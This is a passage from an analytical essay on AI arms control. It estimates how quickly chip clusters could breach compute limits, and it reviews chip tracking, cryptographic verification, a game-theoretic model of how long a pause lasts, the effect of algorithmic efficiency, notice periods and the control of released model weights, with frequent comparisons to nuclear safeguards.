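- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Runs above 10^24 are illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 is illegal.

The upper limit is lower than it may sound. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in 2025.

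The time a run takes follows from simple division:

**training time = training compute / (number of chips × operations per second from each chip).**

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, standard AI chips from the American company Nvidia, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. That implies each chip performs about 990 trillion useful operations a second. The table applies the same rate to larger clusters.

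| Chips | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |

The last column matters because the AI company Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026. A site with 100,000 H100s could therefore do the computing for one of those models in less than twelve days.

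These times are somewhat optimistic for the cheat. They assume that the chips run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision mode, but very large clusters waste some capacity on small jobs. They also leave out collecting data, writing the code and recovering from failed attempts. But a government could do that work beforehand, just as the IAEA assumes that a country has prepared everything except the nuclear material.

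The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within twelve hours of arriving at an international airport. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform four times the computation the legal limit allows, and no government could negotiate sanctions. A working data centre of this size therefore fails the warning-time criterion even if the warning is immediate.

### Moving the alarm to an earlier step

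Conversion takes much longer for a country that still has to build the facilities it needs. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for one drawing a gigawatt of power would take twelve. If countries also gave up their chips and chip factories, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more.

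| What the country already has | Time to a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s in a working data centre | 11.7 days |
| The chips, but no building for them | About 4 to 12 months |
| No chips and no factories to make them | Perhaps a decade or more |

Chip factories take the longest to build of anything in the AI supply chain, and few companies control them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so the bottleneck may not last.

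The draft treaty would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. It would also allow a cap on yearly production, so that no country could build up a large stock of chips and then withdraw. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every existing cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and put it under monitoring. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

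Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to detect from its size and power use, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Smaller sites also train models more slowly. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would pass the legal limit on training compute in under two weeks, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

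Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to detect. They think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in.

Destroying the chips would give far more warning than watching them. Scher and colleagues considered this but decided that the longer breakout time (their term for the whole period from starting work on a superintelligence to finishing it) was not clearly worth losing existing AI services. Lilienthal's consultants faced a similar choice in 1946 and refused to leave the dangerous plants in national hands. The AI draft leaves data centres in national hands and relies on inspectors inside them.

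### What inspectors could check

Cameras can show that the chips are still in the building, but not what the chips are calculating. The owner may also have good reasons to keep the calculations secret, since they can involve customers' data, trade secrets or military work.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way for one government to check another country's AI computations without seeing the data. As the computers in a data centre work, they produce short codes, called cryptographic commitments, from the data they handle. A code reveals nothing about the data, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the data. Later, the owner takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and check whether the calculation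 followed the rules, and the other government sees only the result.

Some AI chips can already produce such codes. Separate devices on the network cables could also produce them, and engineers might design and install these devices within months. Even so, the study concludes that nobody could verify rules about data-centre computing today. It estimates that a crash programme covering a few key sites would take about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. For comparison, it notes that scientists worked on nuclear verification for many years before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used their methods.

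A check is of little use if it comes late, even if it is perfect. Harack and colleagues note that a separate checking facility causes delay, and that a government may insist on further delay to protect its secrets. If the results arrive the next day, a 100,000-chip site could have passed the limit more than twenty hours earlier. For training, a check before the run is more useful, when inspectors can examine the code and data and refuse permission.

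Engineers could also make the conversion slower. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering questions requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The site could still serve customers but would be very bad at training. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that such arrangements could make forbidden training about a hundred times as costly. If the time increased by the same factor, 100,000 chips would need 11.7 days instead of 2.8 hours to reach 10^24, and more than three years to reach 10^26. To restore the original speed, the owner would have to rewire the building in front of the cameras. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for power reactors with structural parts that nobody could remove, for the same reason.

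The remaining option is to respond faster. The draft treaty mentions equipment that could switch chips off remotely, and Finke describes proposals in which each country holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding the key. Such controls would reduce the response time to almost nothing. But Harack and colleagues warn that an enemy could use them as a weapon in a war or a trade dispute. If several governments must agree before anyone uses the controls, a veto could make them useless. Few governments are likely to give a rival that much power over their economies.

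### Why the response window shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause between two countries could last if the monitoring works well enough for them to agree to one. Gan had in mind proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would stop advancing their best models for five years from 2035.

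In Gan's model, one country leads another by six months. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must notice and restart before the follower catches up. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying ideas from the leader. Copying slows down as the gap closes, since there is less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

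**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,**

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the start. Gan's values are 10.6 per cent for δ and about 4.4 for u, which gives 16 months. In the full model, the follower's research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models to help with the work, and the time falls to 12 months.

Each country's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that four times the computing makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A programme that starts cheating in the second year begins from the same position as one that starts on the first day, but has more chips. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the window shrinks from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

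Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. He gives each possible outcome a value:

- Both countries keep the agreement: 2.5.
- A country cheats and the other doesn't respond in time: 3.2 for the cheat.
- Both race: 1.0.
- A country waits while the other advances: 0.6 for the one that waits.

A cheat who is found out in time ends up in a race. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the window is w months, the cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

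**1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, or m × w ≥ 0.383.**

Each country loses 27 × m from monitoring, in the same units. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can't exceed 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556, or one finding every 18 months. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months. It falls below that length at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would rather race than accept the monitoring.

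| Month of the pause | Response window | Chance of catching a cheat in time, at the most both would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 49% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 27% |

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 32 per cent. This test is much weaker than the warning-time criterion, because a country that did cheat would succeed about two times in three. It relies on deterrence, as does the IAEA's defence of its loose detection goals. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time would need more than three times as much monitoring as either side would pay for, even on the first day.

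The date itself is very sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader and does its own research | It never starts |
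| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The example also fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, the date could move forward to month 12.4. A more serious problem is that the model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader that never notices the cheating and restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is worth having, for instance because a government can use it in a crisis. As with dismantled nuclear arsenals, whether the lead lasts long enough to exploit matters more than who is ahead.

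The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast, but the reason for the decline is convincing. The window shrinks because the number of chips grows, and Gan assumes that growth will continue. If a production cap like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft held the number of chips constant, the window in this model would stay at 12 months, unless someone found a way to do more with the same chips.

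### Better algorithms

Developers continually find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains that better software makes this possible. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many different AI tests on one scale and found an improvement of about sixfold a year, faster than earlier work had found.

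This shortens conversion times even if nobody buys another chip. The table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need to train a model as capable as one that required 10^24 operations when the treaty began.

| Years after the treaty begins | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
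| 2 | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 3½ days |

To keep the limit equally strict for three years, negotiators would have to lower it 27-fold at the slower rate and 216-fold at the faster one. A 216-fold cut would put the limit below 10^22, where the draft requires no monitoring. In Gan's model, efficiency gains would have a similar effect to adding chips. If the number of chips doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year, and a threefold gain in efficiency would make that effectively twelvefold. This is not far from the sixteenfold growth in the example where the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

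The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as computing, which it treats as undesirable but unavoidable. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence and protection for whistle-blowers. This would be much harder than counting chips, because research ideas can be developed without a large facility. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

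The gains may be getting faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, conducted an investigation at Anthropic and found the company's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a wide margin of error. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research.

Companies have started to argue about what to measure instead of compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common speed limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who thinks this measure is better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

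Kaplan disagreed in a reply on 4 December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource. Developers now improve models heavily after pretraining, the first stage, through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Pachocki's limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

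Kaplan would rather test finished models, along with other measures such as placing outside auditors inside companies. Testing is more accurate than counting chips, but it comes at the end of the conversion. Counting chips gives earlier warning of a danger that nobody can measure exactly. An agreement would need both, since a low test score today doesn't show how soon the same chips could produce a more capable model.

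### Notice periods and waiting periods

An agreement can also create time by making countries or companies wait. Finke's July 2026 paper is mainly about how a limit on training should end. None of the eight arms control and environmental agreements it examines sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when AI development would be safe to resume. The drawback of a fixed end date is that companies expecting the limits to lapse will prepare, so they will need less time once the limits are gone.

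Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. This provision is meant for a case where a non-member obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. Members must be free to resume their own work before the data centre is finished, and the fastest such construction took about four months. The rule applies the warning-time criterion, with the notice period as the response time, but it leaves no margin. If members notice the construction a month after it begins, their notice period will not have ended when the non-member starts training. Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster. The rule also does little about a member that wants to leave for its own advantage, since that member could start a large training run after four months with chips it already has.

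In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a shorter wait. After finishing a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei presents the proposals as a minimum, doubts that good management can make the risks small, and considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate.

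A stronger model speeds up the research that leads to its successor, so delaying its use in that research would give evaluators time to find problems before the successor is built. Two or three months may be enough for testing, but it is too short to pass a new law or impose international sanctions, so somebody would already need the authority to extend the delay.

A country that waits alone risks losing its lead. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so one wait of 90 days would use up more than 40 per cent of it. Gan's model is somewhat more reassuring, because in it a follower that depends on copying slows down as it gets closer. Repeated waits would still erode the lead unless the other country waited too.

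### Finished models and drones

Military use of an existing model may require no training run. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already on the internet, and their draft limits only large modifications.

An example from 2025 suggests how quickly a trained model can be put to military use. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January. Reuters later reported that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, had presented a military support vehicle in February that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the vehicle used R1, fitting the model took a few weeks at most. But a presentation is weak evidence that a vehicle would work in battle, and Norinco must have designed the rest of it much earlier.

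On 1 June Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from lorries nearby. According to 404 Media, the drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists had started about 18 years earlier. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken a year and a half to prepare. As with the airliners of the 1930s, adapting the machine took far less time than planning how to use it. Unlike the airliners, Ukraine's drones did serious damage. Eighteen months would have been plenty of warning if Russia had noticed any of the preparations, but it apparently learned of them only when the drones took off.

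In mid-September Anthropic detected someone using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into computer systems. It later attributed the activity to a group backed by the Chinese state, which had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic investigated for about ten days and closed the accounts as it found them. It could respond this quickly because the model ran on its own servers, where it could see the activity and cut it off. If a group runs downloaded weights on its own computers, no outsider can monitor or stop its use of the model.

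A developer can try to leave dangerous skills out of a model before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33. So the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement:

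**(81 − 33) / (90.5 − 33) = 0.83.**

This is probably partly because hacking relies on general programming skill, which customers want. The measure was worth taking because it made the model somewhat less useful to attackers, but a user who wanted to convert it would still start with most of the hacking ability. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after launching the model, and could not withdraw them afterwards.

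Drones and other mobile devices are even harder to control by treaty. Harack and colleagues rate the rules for AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and expect only limited improvement after five years of serious effort. Inspectors would have to show that a model obeys the rules and that the same model is inside the device. The owner can install different software after they leave, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. A ban on updates would solve it, but armed forces update software often and would be unlikely to accept one.

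The study considers some alternatives. A government could show that a drone's computer is too weak for full autonomy, much as the rules of 1922 kept German aircraft too slow to be good bombers. Or the drone could record its decisions for a neutral body to examine, perhaps years later, which might deter illegal use but would give no warning of it. Any close inspection is also risky, because an enemy can use almost any detail of a weapon's design to defeat it. A government might accept that risk for a few large missiles, but it is less likely to for thousands of cheap drones that it changes every few weeks.

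### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with nuclear control is most useful for chips. Like enrichment plants, large AI clusters are expensive and specialised, and they need a lot of electricity. A government can limit how many exist, put them in declared places and watch them continuously, as the IAEA already watches nuclear sites with more than a thousand cameras. AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for thousands, so a hidden stock of chips loses value if inspectors control the factories. As in Iran, a limit on installed machines gives little warning if a country can replace or add to them quickly.

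One objection to the comparison is that the endpoint is less certain for AI than for a bomb. Experts disagree about how much material a bomb needs, but the physics limits it to a range, and the amount doesn't fall every year. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP as a cautious guess and expect to revise it. A treaty would therefore need a body that can lower the limit quickly. Under their proposal, its director could do so for thirty days without waiting for governments to agree.

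The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for trained models. A country that diverts 25 kg of uranium-235 has enough for perhaps one or two bombs, and inspectors may find the rest still in storage. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy works equally well on any suitable computer. Inspectors cannot later establish that all the copies are gone. Developers who keep a model on their own servers can still detect misuse and close accounts within days. For downloadable models, governments have to decide on any restrictions before the weights are published, because afterwards they have no material to recover and no slow step left to monitor.
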